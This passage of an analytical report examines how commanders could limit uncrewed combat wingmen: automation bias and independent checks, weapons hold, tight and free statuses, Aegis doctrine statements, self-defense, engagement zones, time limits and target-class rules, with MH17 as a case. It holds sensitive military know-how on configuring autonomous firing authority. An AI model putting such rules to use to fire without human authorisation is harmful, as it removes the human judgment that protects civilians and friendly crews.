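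One measure is to have the display show the target's origin, radar signals and behaviour, and ask the pilot to classify it, before revealing the software's recommendation. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, and most participants resisted wrong advice. But every participant answered before seeing the advice, so the experiments can't show how much the order helped. Classifying first also takes time, unless the pilot does it well before the launch decision.

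Another is to show the software's level of confidence. In the MIT simulation, people treated all probabilities alike when the display did not show uncertainty visually. A wingman that labels one track hostile on strong evidence and another on weak evidence should therefore make the difference easy to see.

People don't always make good use of such information, though. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when Kahn and colleagues described an adviser as extensively tested as when the researchers described it as still being tested. Young civilians hardly responded to the difference. The researchers take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible in real life, where tested systems usually are better. In the experiment, however, both advisers were wrong equally often, so the "extensively tested" label increased participants' confidence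 even though the advice was no better. A pilot needs to know how strong the evidence is for the particular target, as well as how the software performed in trials.

Designers can also require an independent check. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective measures make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it themselves. Explanations alone can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

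An independent check must use different evidence. If the wingman identifies a target from its radar signals, the pilot could check that identification against the track's starting point or another aircraft's sensor. Rereading the same label adds nothing. Asking "Are you sure?" after every approval would probably add little, because the pilot would soon learn to tap twice without checking again.

Sharing requests among a crew gives each person more time per target. In an F-15E, the weapons system officer could answer requests while the pilot flies. A crew could instead have two people check the same shot. Suppose each misses one wrong recommendation in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one in a hundred. But if they look at the same misleading display, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second may assume that the first has already checked.

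Engineers can also leave some steps to people on purpose. When Cummings and Guerlain planned a control screen for the Tactical Tomahawk missile, they considered it as important to find the tasks that should not be automated as to find those that should. For a wingman, software could compute the range and launch time but leave the final step of the identification to the pilot. General Cropsey's model for a good display is a phone, which hides complex electronics behind a simple screen. That model suits the launch calculation well but the identification less well, because a simple screen would hide disagreements between sensors about a target, which the pilot needs to see.

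An air force could test all of these measures in a simulator by planting false requests among the real ones, including some that label an airliner or a friendly jet as hostile. The testers would count how many false requests pilots approved and how many sound ones they refused as the number of wingmen rose from one to two, four and eight. Fighter crews would have to take part, with a full flying workload, and the false requests would have to be rare enough that pilots did not expect one every few minutes. Such a test would fit Cropsey's stated aim for the Air Force to make its errors in virtual training before it puts lives at risk.

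## Weapons control status and rules of engagement delegated in advance

A commander can reduce the number of requests a pilot must answer by deciding some of them before any target appears. Air defense commanders already do this by setting a weapons control status of hold, tight or free, because a missile battery may have only seconds to react.

### Hold, tight and free

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), its manual on air and missile defense, defines the settings as follows:

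- Under weapons hold, the most restrictive, units may fire only in self-defense or when a proper higher authority orders it.
- Under weapons tight, the normal setting, units may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement.
- Under weapons free, the least restrictive, units may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly under those rules.

The Army took these definitions from the joint manual of the time. The Pentagon reissued that manual in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The definitions cover fighters as well as ground launchers, so they would need little rewording to include an uncrewed wingman.

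Weapons tight permits attacks only on aircraft identified as hostile. Weapons free differs only in that it also permits attacks on unidentified aircraft. Suppose controllers are tracking 20 aircraft and have identified four as hostile and ten as friendly or neutral. The other six, which they can't identify, are three enemy fighters, two friendly jets with broken transponders and an airliner. Weapons tight permits attacks on four aircraft and lets three enemy fighters through. Weapons free permits attacks on ten, including every enemy but also the two friendly jets and the airliner.

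### Who sets the status, and what it leaves to others

An area air defense commander, usually the senior air commander in a theater, sets the status for a particular area and time. The status can apply to one kind of weapon, one block of airspace or one kind of target, so the same airspace could be weapons free against cruise missiles and weapons tight against jets.

The commander can pass this authority down to regional and sector commanders, and from them to the tactical level. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a nonbinding advisory that explains doctrine, recommends delegating air defense authorities to the lowest practical level. It describes an air battle manager aboard a radar aircraft as capable of filling a regional or sector commander's role. An officer in another aircraft, who might not be the pilot leading the wingman, could therefore change the wingman's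 weapons control status in mid-flight.

Weapons control status is one part of the rules of engagement. The U.S. Army manual lists six categories of air defense rules, including self-defense, criteria for identifying targets, and orders about individual targets. The joint force commander approves the rules for the whole region, and weapons control status is an adjustable setting within them.

Setting the weapons control status is also separate from declaring a track hostile, which requires identification authority (the authority to label an unknown contact). The highest headquarters able to manage engagements normally keeps this authority, but short-range units often receive it because they have so little time to react to their targets.

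A weapons control status sets conditions for firing but does not order an attack. The order "engage" directs or authorizes a unit to attack one designated target. If a controller declares a track hostile under weapons tight, the status's condition for firing is met, but nobody has told the wingman to fire. Under what the Army calls centralized control, the unit must still ask a higher headquarters for permission to attack that target. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors and steps in only when necessary.

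Some of the names are easy to confuse. "Weapons hold" is a standing status, while "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if technically possible, to stop missiles already in flight. Nobody can recall an AIM-120, so a wingman could obey this order only for missiles it had not yet launched. "Cease fire" stops further shots at a target but lets missiles in flight continue.

Because these authorities are separate, a commander could give a wingman some of them and not others. For example, the wingman might be free to attack any track that a human controller had declared hostile. A person would then have considered that aircraft's identity, but not whether this wingman should fire at it now. The controller could also declare the target hostile early, while it was still out of range. In the earlier example, with 67 seconds from detection to launch, the software needs 42 seconds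 once it no longer has to send a request. Eight wingmen could then launch on time, whereas only two could when the pilot had to approve each shot.

US policy would probably still classify such a wingman as an autonomous weapon. A controller who labels a track hostile on everyone's display has identified it but not necessarily selected it for attack.

### Turning the status into software conditions

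A missile crew can act on the words "weapons tight" because its members have been trained in the conditions the order leaves unstated, whereas software must have every condition spelled out. Before applying any status, the software has to confirm that the message is genuine and still in force, and that it covers this wingman, this kind of target and the target's airspace. If two statuses seem to apply, the safer design is to follow the stricter one.

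| Status | The wingman may fire if | If evidence of identity is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | An authorized person has ordered an attack on this track, or a self-defense rule applies | It holds fire |
| Tight | The track meets the current hostile criteria, or an authorized person has declared it hostile, and the wingman has not lost it since | It holds fire |
| Free | Working checks have not identified the track as friendly or neutral | It may fire |

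The last row adds the word "neutral" to the Army's one-sentence definition of weapons free. That definition excludes only targets identified as friendly, so it does not strictly exclude an airliner that controllers have identified as neutral. No trained officer would read the order as permission to attack the airliner, and other rules protect it. But a wingman programmed with only that definition could attack it.

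Working checks matter just as much. One way to recognise a friendly aircraft is to send a coded radio challenge and wait for the right reply, but if the equipment that sends the challenge fails, every aircraft appears not to reply. This fault makes a wingman more cautious under weapons tight, because it can confirm fewer targets as hostile, but more dangerous under weapons free, because it can no longer use replies to rule out friendly aircraft. The software should therefore test the equipment on an aircraft it knows to be friendly, such as its leader's, and stop using weapons free if no reply arrives.

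Weapons free has another gap when software identifies aircraft by probability. Suppose the software calculates a 70 percent chance that a contact is friendly, and its designers require 95 percent for a positive identification (both figures are invented). The contact is not positively identified as friendly, so weapons free permits an attack on an aircraft that is probably friendly. A commander could forbid attacks whenever the chance of a friend or a neutral exceeds 5 percent. But the software would then have to calculate at least a 95 percent chance that the contact was hostile, which is what weapons tight already requires.

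Each status also defines only what a unit *may* do. Under weapons free, doctrine lets the crew at the launcher choose whether to fire on a contact or let it pass. Software can make that choice only if someone writes a rule for it, such as firing only at contacts that could reach the tanker within five minutes. Whoever writes that rule makes a decision that the commander's order left open.

According to the U.S. Army manual, a firing unit that loses all contact with its headquarters continues under the existing rules and status, and its commander takes full responsibility for what it does. A wingman has no commander aboard. If the area changed from free to tight at 2 a.m. because airliners were returning, a jammed wingman would not receive the change. Designers could make the looser permissions expire, so that free lapsed to tight after ten minutes without renewal, and tight later lapsed to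 hold.

The Air Force has promised that a human will make every decision to release a weapon, so it cannot use weapons tight or weapons free to let a CCA fire without a pilot's approval. The same software could still provide a safeguard when a pilot approves each shot. Under weapons tight, for instance, the display could block approval for any track that nobody had declared hostile.

### One unidentified contact under each status

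In another hypothetical case, a jet is flying towards a friendly tanker at 250 metres per second. It gives no friend-or-foe reply, matches no known flight plan and has its radar off. A wingman 70 kilometres away is tracking it but can't tell what type it is.

Under weapons hold, the wingman tracks the jet and reports it. A commander could let the wingman move into position to attack, which air defenders treat as a separate permission from firing. The wingman fires only if someone orders an attack on that jet or a self-defense rule applies.

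Under weapons free, the wingman may fire at a jet once its working checks have failed to show that the jet is friendly or neutral, even if it has learned nothing else about the jet.

Under weapons tight, the result depends on what the commander accepts as proof of hostility. The U.S. Army manual lists grounds for declaring an aircraft hostile, such as beginning to attack, appearing to be in an attack posture, or not giving an appropriate friendly code. If the commander accepts a missing code alone as enough, the wingman may attack this jet under weapons tight, as it could under weapons free. If the commander also requires a takeoff from an enemy base or a radar signal that matches an enemy fighter, the wingman holds fire.

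The people who write the hostile criteria decide how careful a wingman would be under "weapons tight." Software that applies those criteria without a human is in practice declaring targets hostile. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019), since revised, urges "great caution" in using autonomous combat identification for air defense because of the danger of friendly fire.

### Aegis doctrine statements

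The US Navy has already turned orders of this kind into software. Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, connects radars, computers and missiles. According to NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, Aegis goes from detecting a target to engaging it in seconds. Operators choose a weapon, and the computers calculate when to fire and where to intercept. When speed matters most, the system automates critical tasks.

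The crew controls much of this automation through doctrine statements, which are stored rules that pair criteria, such as a track's speed, range, bearing and identification, with a response. Under a hypothetical statement, the system might engage any track that is not identified as friendly, is within 30 kilometres, is on a bearing between 040 and 100 degrees, and is approaching at more than 500 metres per second. The crew prepares the statements in advance and activates them when needed to respond to a threat.

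In most Aegis modes, a person must act before a missile leaves the ship. In the most automatic mode, called auto-special, the crew delegates permission in advance, and the system fires at tracks that meet the criteria unless the crew stops it.

The Ship Self-Defense System, a similar system on other ships, can either recommend engagements to operators or fire by itself, according to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. It grew out of a June 1993 test aboard the USS Whidbey Island that combined data from radars, an infrared sensor and a receiver of enemy radar signals into a single picture of the tracks (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001). The engineers linked that picture to a missile launcher and a gun. If a wingman had the same two options, an air force could test it by having the software spend months applying its criteria only to make recommendations, while analysts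 compared those recommendations with pilots' decisions.

Aegis is the closest working precedent for a wingman under pre-delegated authority, but much of what makes it acceptable depends on its being aboard a crewed ship. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre, Horowitz's co-author, rejects the claim that Aegis is already an unsupervised weapon. To make it one, he says, the Navy would have to set a ship to auto-special, point it at enemy territory and have "everybody get off the ship". Sailors now sit beside the system and can switch it off in real time, whereas a wingman's supervisor depends on a radio link that an enemy could jam.

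The criteria also work less well on an aircraft. A warship moves so slowly that an airliner flying straight at it at 250 metres per second closes at about that speed, well below the invented statement's threshold of 500. A wingman flying towards the same airliner at 300 metres per second would measure a closing speed of 550, which meets the speed condition. Engineers could fix this by using the target's own speed, but range and bearing also change as the wingman moves, and it covers 18 kilometres every minute. A ship's crew can study the air routes around them before they activate a statement, whereas a wingman may cross several such routes in one flight.

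A ship's position also helps its crew identify threats, because few innocent objects fly low and very fast directly at a warship. A track that does is probably a missile. But an aircraft flying towards a wingman in open sky may just be on its way somewhere, and its pilot may not know the wingman is there. An approach towards a tanker or a fixed line on the map would be better evidence of a threat, but criteria measured from those would suit a wingman on guard better than one sent out to hunt.

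### Whether the same order delegates more to a machine

Suppose the jet approaching the tanker turns away at 55 kilometres and starts a slow descent towards the nearest airport. Weapons free still permits an attack, because nobody has identified the jet. But a fighter pilot might recognise it as an airliner that has lost its radio and transponder to an electrical failure and is looking for somewhere to land. The pilot can consider this even though it isn't in the order, while software would account for it only if a designer had anticipated it.

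When a commander declares weapons free, a pilot has permission to fire but still decides whether to do so. The main objection to giving an uncrewed wingman the same order is that its software fires whenever its conditions are met, which makes the order much closer to an instruction.

The Army's practice gives the objection some support. Crews of the Avenger, a vehicle that carries short-range missiles, usually start an engagement themselves, relying on what they can see and on the weapons control status. For Patriot, which has a much longer range, a higher authority typically orders each engagement. A wingman that fired AIM-120s under weapons free would have the Avenger crew's freedom without their view of the target. However, the Army also delegates to Avenger crews because small drones leave no time to ask, so its practice doesn't prove that seeing the target is what justifies the freedom.

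Defenders of delegation can reply that a pilot 60 kilometres away can't see the target either. U.S. Air Force doctrine from 2019 describes electronic methods as the fastest and most reliable means of identification, and visual ones as less practical. Pilots must also follow the rules of engagement, even against their instincts. A pilot and a computer that apply the same criteria to the same tracks should usually reach the same answer, and the computer won't fire out of fear or fatigue.

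The reply is right about eyesight, but the pilot in the example never saw the airliner. The pilot and the software both had the track data showing the turn and the descent, but the pilot also knew what a crew in trouble might do. A pilot may also hear a controller mention a missing flight, or remember from the morning's briefing that a friendly squadron was due back late. Such knowledge helps most in judging an aircraft's intent, which the Air Force doctrine counts as a third level of combat identification, after its side and its type. The definitions of tight and free do not mention intent.

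It is unclear how often a pilot's judgment would prevent a wrong shot. A pilot with only seconds to decide may miss the descent, and there seems to be no public count of how often pilots under weapons free hold fire for reasons outside the rules. The objection therefore shows that the order delegates more to a machine than to a pilot, but not how much more.

A commander who wants to delegate the same amount to a pilot and an uncrewed wingman should give the wingman a narrower order. Pilots might fly under weapons free while their wingmen stay under weapons tight and wait for a human to declare each target hostile. The wingman's software could also refer unusual contacts to a pilot, such as one that turns away or descends, but it could detect only the kinds of unusual behavior its designers had built it to measure.

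### Self-defense with nobody aboard

Self-defense is an exception to every status, including weapons hold. American rules of engagement permit it in response to a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or hostile intent (the threat of imminent attack). Weapons hold therefore restrains a wingman less if the wingman may defend itself. If that wingman's software treats an enemy radar lock as hostile intent, an enemy pilot could free it to fire by locking on to it.

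Doctrine does not settle whether a wingman may fire in self-defense. The U.S. Army manual requires commanders to do whatever is necessary to protect "their forces and equipment" from air attack. A wingman is equipment, so this wording supports letting it fire. But the duty belongs to human commanders. On this reading, the wingman has no right to defend itself, and a commander decides beforehand whether its software may use force to protect property.

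The U.S. Air Force advisory describes self-defense as friendly forces defending themselves with their own weapons. Whether this extends to defending others depends on the special instructions for the operation. Applied literally to a wingman, this could give the software standing permission to kill an enemy pilot to save its own empty aircraft, but require extra instructions before it could do the same to save its leader.

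The usual moral reason for a broad right of self-defense is that nobody should have to wait to be killed. That reason applies to the F-22 pilot but not to the uncrewed wingman. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Retaliation differs from self-defense, but deciding whether a wingman may fire to protect itself also means weighing lives against a machine.

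There are still practical reasons to let a wingman protect itself. Its loss could expose the leader behind it, and an enemy who knows wingmen never fire back could destroy them one by one at little risk. If a wingman is shielding a crewed aircraft, saving the wingman could also save the crew.

A rule based only on hostile acts is less useful than it sounds, because the wingman's return shot may arrive too late. In the illustrative engagement, two aircraft fly at each other at 300 metres per second each, and missiles average 1,000. If an enemy fires from 60 kilometres, its missile closes on the wingman at 1,300 metres per second and arrives after 46 seconds. After about 35 seconds, the missile's own seeker takes over and it no longer needs corrections from the enemy aircraft. If the wingman fires back five seconds after the enemy's launch, its missile arrives at about 49 seconds, three seconds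 after the wingman has been hit. Firing back helps mainly if it frightens the enemy pilot into turning away before the seeker takes over, which would cut off the corrections to the missile.

To destroy the attacker in time, the wingman would have to fire before the enemy did, on evidence of hostile intent, which is much weaker than evidence of an actual attack. Sensors can detect a missile launch, but a radar lock or a high-speed approach may be a threat, a warning or a routine inspection. In peacetime, fighters often fly close to foreign military aircraft to look at them or drive them off, and human crews usually tolerate it. A wingman that treated such behaviour as an imminent attack could start a war to protect an uncrewed aircraft.

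A commander could set separate rules for defending a crewed aircraft and for the wingman defending itself. To protect a crewed aircraft, the wingman might fire at an attacker that had already launched a missile, if the special instructions allowed it. To protect itself, it might only maneuver and jam unless a human approved a shot. Under weapons hold, a threatened wingman would then still need human approval to fire in its own defense, and some wingmen that could have fired first would be lost.

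## Engagement zones, kill boxes and time limits

As well as setting a weapons control status, commanders can limit where and when a wingman may fire. Software can apply these limits more reliably, since it is much easier to compare a position with a map, or a time with a clock, than to recognise an enemy. But the limits protect an innocent aircraft only if it stays out of the area while the permission lasts. (The speeds, distances and traffic rates in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

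### Fighter, missile and joint zones

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), since reissued, describes three main kinds of engagement zone. In a fighter engagement zone, fighters are normally responsible for engaging air threats. In a missile engagement zone, missile batteries on land or ships have that responsibility. In a joint engagement zone, fighters and missile batteries engage threats at the same time.

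Separate zones help prevent friendly fire. Inside a fighter zone, a missile battery can generally fire only in self-defense or at a target that has been positively identified as hostile and that a higher authority has assigned to it. A joint zone removes this separation, so commanders use one only when they trust their shared track picture and can keep missiles away from friendly fighters. They may still accept some risk to their own aircraft if, for example, low-flying cruise missiles are approaching and every available weapon must be free to engage them.

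A zone determines which kind of weapon is responsible for engagements there, but does not authorize anyone to fire. Someone with engagement authority still decides whether to attack each threat. In the manual's example, a sector commander or higher holds this authority for enemy aircraft, while individual short-range units hold it for cruise missiles and drones. A wingman patrolling a fighter zone would therefore need a separate order before it could fire without further approval.

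The manual's definition of a fighter zone does not specify whether uncrewed aircraft count as fighters. A commander could put wingmen in the same zone as crewed fighters or give them a zone closed to crewed aircraft. A separate zone would remove most of the danger of a wingman killing a friendly crew, but it would also keep wingmen away from the leaders they are supposed to fly beside.

### Why a kill box suits air combat only partly

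A kill box seems like the obvious model for such a zone. According to *JP 3-09*, the American joint manual on fire support, it lets forces attack surface targets without further coordination, keeps other aircraft and ground troops out, and separates the attacking aircraft from friendly artillery fire. The manual stresses that a kill box is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately". Attackers must still follow the rules of engagement and the law of war.

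*Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) traces kill boxes to the 1991 Gulf War, when each was a map square with sides of about 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres). For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners divided each square into nine smaller ones. When a box was "open", aircraft attacked ground targets inside it, and the army agreed not to fire into it above a set altitude. But planners had labelled every square on the map a kill box, so a controller could send a pilot to a "kill box" just to refuel. A 2005 manual ended this double meaning by giving map squares a separate name. Software that treated being in a kill box as permission to attack would need that distinction.

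The idea transfers poorly to air combat because aircraft move so fast. A tank travelling at 10 metres per second takes about an hour and a half to cross a box 56 kilometres wide, whereas a jet at 300 metres per second takes three minutes. A commander can expect many of the vehicles in an hour-old satellite photograph to still be there, but almost every aircraft in an hour-old picture of the sky will have moved.

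Altitude is also less useful for keeping aircraft separate from targets and other traffic in air combat than in a kill box. Attackers in a kill box fly above their targets, and planners can assign artillery shells and aircraft to different layers. In air combat, enemy fighters, friendly fighters and airliners may all fly at the same height. Friendly aircraft also cross the area on their way to and from other missions.

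A commander of wingmen could still borrow some parts of the kill box: a three-dimensional boundary, published start and end times, and a rule that keeps everyone else out. The last matters most, because a wingman can't shoot down a friendly aircraft by mistake if none are within reach. However, a military can enforce that rule only on its own forces, and has to persuade or warn everyone else.

### Setting up, opening and closing a zone

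Planners generally set missile zones first, to suit the range of the batteries and the places they defend. They then add fighter zones to support patrols. A fighter zone normally starts above the altitude that separates helicopters from other aircraft and extends to the highest altitude that the patrolling fighters or the main enemy aircraft can reach. Where a fighter zone and a missile zone overlap on the map, planners can put one above the other.

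The commander then has to tell everyone about the kill box. An airspace control order lists the blocks of airspace in use and when each takes effect. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) argues that every kill box should appear on this order or an update to it, because otherwise some units may not know that the box exists. Early in past large wars, staff may have updated the order up to 12 times a day.

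Any of these updates could change where a wingman may fire, so the message has to arrive in a form its software can read. The history of the kill box gives some reason to doubt that it will. The planning system that produced the order was limited to a message format from 2004, which had no code for a kill box in its newer sense. The 2014 and 2018 editions of the kill box manual therefore contained instructions that the military's digital systems could not carry out, and the problem came to light only in a review that began in 2020. Fillman and DeFore report that a 2021 test produced a workable format, but staff still had to track by hand which boxes were open.

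The services restrict access to the later manuals, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022) and *Airspace Control* (2023), so the public cannot easily tell how much has changed. Pilots can work around a faulty message by radioing a controller, but a wingman has to act on the data it received.

The safest default is to treat every zone as closed until the wingman receives a valid order that gives the zone's corners, floor, ceiling, and opening and closing times. The wingman can apply the closing time with its own clock, even if jamming has cut its link. Closing a zone early is harder because a message has to get through, so a zone, like a loose weapons control status, is safer if it lapses unless renewed. Suppose an airliner diverts towards a zone at 2:20 a.m. while the wingman is jammed. If the zone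 closes at 4 a.m., the wingman keeps its permission to fire for another 100 minutes. If the zone has to be renewed every 20 minutes, the wingman loses that permission by 2:40 at the latest.

Some zones move. Naval groups usually centre a missile zone on the aircraft carrier or other ship they are protecting, and a commander could draw a similar zone around a tanker aircraft for wingmen to guard. A tanker flying at 200 metres per second would move the zone 240 kilometres in 20 minutes, so planners would have to check the traffic along its whole route.

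### The directive's limit on time and area

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a semi-autonomous or autonomous weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that is "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Before a weapon that needs senior review enters formal development, officials must also check that its design meets this requirement.

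The clause sets no maximum time or area, because both depend on what the humans intend. A commander who wanted wingmen to hunt over an entire sea for a week could still comply, though the directive's separate requirement for appropriate human judgment might rule out such an order. The clause mainly protects against a weapon that continues after its users expected it to stop, such as a wingman that chases a fleeing fighter for 100 kilometres because no one specified where it should turn back.

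The word "complete" makes the clause stricter than a limit on launches, because the missile must also reach its target before the zone closes. If the zone closes at 4:00 a.m. and the missile needs a minute to arrive, the wingman should stop launching at 3:59.

Nobody can recall the missile after launch, so the wingman can comply with the limits only by not firing when the missile's flight might end after the time limit or outside the zone.

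### What the boundary binds

An order to "engage hostile aircraft inside the zone" is ambiguous, because the wingman, the target and the point where the missile hits can be in different places. Suppose a wingman fires at an enemy fighter 40 kilometres to its east and 10 kilometres inside the zone's eastern edge. The fighter immediately turns and flies east at 300 metres per second, and the missile averages 1,000. Ignoring the time the turn takes, the fighter leaves the zone after 33 seconds. The missile reaches it after 57 seconds, 7 kilometres outside the zone.

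If the boundary restricts only the wingman's position, the wingman may take this shot as long as it is inside the zone when it fires. It could also do so if the fighter had been outside the zone from the start. This kind of boundary keeps the wingman out of neutral airspace and away from other friendly aircraft, but does not limit which targets it may shoot at outside the zone.

If the boundary applies to the target's position at launch, the shot is still allowed. Software can easily check this rule, and it ensures that the wingman attacks only aircraft that entered the zone. But the missile hits in airspace that the commander may never have checked, and the eastern edge might be there because an airline route runs just beyond it.

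If the boundary applies to the point of impact, the wingman must predict where the target could go and refuse the shot if the target could leave the zone before the missile arrives. In the example, a fleeing fighter covers 17 kilometres before the missile reaches it, so a cautious rule would allow 40-kilometre shots only at targets at least 17 kilometres from every edge. In a zone 60 kilometres square, this leaves a central area 26 kilometres square, less than a fifth of the zone. Shots from 20 kilometres need a margin of only about 9 kilometres, which leaves roughly half the zone, but the wingman must get much closer to the enemy.

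The directive's clause fits the impact rule best because it concerns where engagements finish. Planners could make that rule more practical by drawing two boundaries. The target would have to be inside the inner one at launch, and planners would clear other aircraft from everything inside the outer one. Similarly, NATO lets fighters chase a target into a "crossover zone" beyond the missile zone to finish an interception.

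A missile that misses may fly on for several kilometres, so it could end up beyond even the outer boundary. The wingman should also keep guiding a missile after its target crosses the line. In the example, the missile is still about 17 kilometres behind the target at that point and needs corrections.

### Software near a boundary

A boundary on the wingman's own position is the only one of the three that the wingman can obey just by steering, but even this has caused trouble in a test. On the autonomy software's first live flight, the software had to work out which way to turn to stay inside its marked area, and it made an inappropriate turn. Search intervened to correct it and to reduce the risk of another unexpected turn and a possible mid-air collision. He does not report that the aircraft left the area. He does not name the aircraft in that passage, but the CCA he operated was the YFQ-42A.

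He considers the task easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot, which follows fixed rules. But software that chooses its own actions may find a route nobody expected. If one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, for example, a human pilot adjusts the route, whereas the software might cut across it to cover more ground instead of following the new edge. Search also suggests that software trained in a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a different mission than to an area of another shape.

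One mistake on a first flight is weak evidence of how often mature software would make it, but it suggests that engineers should not rely on the aircraft's steering software to enforce limits on firing. A separate program can use simple geometry to check whether a position is inside a boundary, and block the launch if it is not. That program needs accurate positions for both the wingman and the target. If the target's track could be wrong by 2 kilometres, the program should block shots at any target tracked within 2 kilometres of the edge.

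### How a judgment ages

Suppose a commander checks a zone and finds no innocent aircraft in it. On average, one non-hostile aircraft enters every ten hours, a rate of 0.1 per hour. The chance that one enters in any given second is about 1 in 36,000. Multiplying together the chances that none enters in each second gives the chance that none enters for *t* hours, which is very close to *e* to the power of −0.1*t*, where *e* is about 2.718. The chance that at least one enters is therefore:

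1 − *e*^(−0.1*t*)

This is about 3 percent over 20 minutes and 45 percent over six hours. Changing the rate shows how much depends on knowing the traffic:

| Non-hostile entries per hour | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 1 | 28% | 63% | 86% | 99.8% |

The formula assumes that the zone is empty at the start, that the rate stays constant and that each aircraft arrives independently. Real traffic breaks the last two assumptions. Airliners follow schedules, and a storm or a closed route can send a dozen the same way within an hour. If aircraft arrive in groups at the same average rate, the chance that any enter the zone is lower, but many more are in danger when they do.

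The formula gives the chance that an aircraft is exposed to danger, which is higher than the chance of a wrong shot because not every aircraft that enters the zone is shot down. Suppose one in 50 of these aircraft would meet the wingman's criteria for a hostile target, and the wingman would fire at it. The chance of a wrong shot over six hours would be about 1.2 percent. But if an air force opened 100 such zones during a war, the chance of at least one wrong shot would be about 70 percent.

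A judgment about who will be in the zone goes out of date quickly because aircraft can arrive from far away. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second that enters the zone within the next 20 minutes is now at most 300 kilometres from its edge. A controller with a good radar picture and a list of planned departures could know about most of these aircraft. One that enters in six hours could now be 5,400 kilometres away, or still on the ground, and its crew may not yet know that they will have to change course.

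A short permission can also depend on an old judgment. The overnight commander's window lasted only two hours, but her knowledge of the traffic was at least five and a half hours old when the wingman fired. A short window reduces the number of aircraft that can enter the zone, but it doesn't update what she knew.

Before renewing the permission, the controller also needs to look for everything that could enter the zone before the next check. An airliner crosses a zone 60 kilometres wide in about four minutes. If the controller looks only inside the zone, once every 20 minutes, there is an 80 percent chance that the airliner will enter and leave between checks.

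### Flight 17 and the empty sky

A commander cannot assume that the risk is negligible, because civilian aircraft sometimes fly over wars. On July 17, 2014, a Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. Fighting had gone on below for months, and armed groups had already shot down several Ukrainian military aircraft. Ukraine had closed the airspace to airliners only up to 32,000 feet, and Flight 17 was flying at 33,000 feet on an open route.

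Dutch investigators counted 160 airliners over eastern Ukraine that day before the authorities closed the airspace completely, or very roughly ten an hour. At that rate, the formula gives a 96 percent chance that at least one airliner would enter that airspace within 20 minutes. A planner who had assumed one every ten hours would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about 100.

The altitude limit also shows why it matters what a boundary restricts. Ukraine's limit restricted where airliners could fly, but a Buk missile can climb far above 32,000 feet. Flight 17 was only 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) above the closed airspace. If a commander had set an engagement zone's ceiling at 32,000 feet and applied it only to the target's position at launch, a missile that lost its target could still have locked onto an airliner just above the zone.

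The case shows that governments and airlines may keep using the sky above a war, even when people below are shooting at aircraft. The investigators concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace as a precaution. The military that plans a zone may have no power to close civil routes, so it has to check which ones are open and watch the actual traffic. A human crew on the ground fired the missile, so the case is not evidence about how a wingman's software would behave. Recognising an airliner that enters the zone anyway is a separate problem of combat identification.

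### A small zone for a long time or a large one for a short time

Suppose a commander can choose between a zone 60 kilometres square for six hours and one 240 kilometres square for 20 minutes. The large zone covers 16 times the area, but its border is only four times as long. If innocent aircraft cross the region evenly in all directions, the rate at which they enter a zone is proportional to the length of its border. If the small zone averages 0.1 entries per hour, the large one averages 0.4. The chance that at least one aircraft enters is then 45 percent for the small zone over six hours but only 12 percent for the large one over 20 minutes. The large zone would have to stay open for 90 minutes to reach 45 percent.

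The large zone is more likely to have an innocent aircraft in it at the start, but a controller can look for one before opening the zone. The safety margin at the edges also takes up a smaller share of the large zone. With a 17-kilometre margin, a wingman could use about 74 percent of the large zone, compared with 19 percent of the small one.

Real airliners, however, follow routes rather than crossing evenly in all directions, which favours the small zone. Planners may be able to fit it between two routes, where there is little traffic all night, while a zone 240 kilometres wide would probably cover several. They would also have to warn more friendly units about the large zone and move more of them out, which may take longer than the 20 minutes it stays open.

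The best combination of zone size and time limit may depend on the mission. A large zone for a short time suits wingmen that sweep ahead of an attack, while those guarding a base are better served by a small zone for a long time. To guard a base all night, a commander could also have a controller renew permission for a small zone every 20 minutes, after checking the traffic within 300 kilometres of the zone's edge. The wingmen would then never act on a traffic check more than 20 minutes old, but they would stop firing whenever the link failed or the controller missed a renewal.

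## Target-class restrictions and the reliability of combat identification

A wingman that obeys its zone and its time limit can still meet an airliner there. To reduce that danger, a commander can add a target-class restriction, for example to cruise missiles or uncrewed aircraft only. But software has to infer what an object is from incomplete evidence, so the restriction protects other aircraft only as well as the wingman can tell them apart. (Figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source or a historical case.)

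### What a class can be

| Permitted class | What the wingman must establish | What else could match |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | The object is a missile | A crewed jet flying fast and straight |
| Uncrewed aircraft | Nobody is aboard | A light aircraft, or a crewed jet of similar size |
| Named fighter types | The object is, for example, a Su-35 | The same type in a neutral or friendly air force |
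| Emitting radars | The object is transmitting with a listed radar | Anyone else who bought that radar |
| Any military aircraft | The object is not civilian | Friendly fighters and neutral transports |

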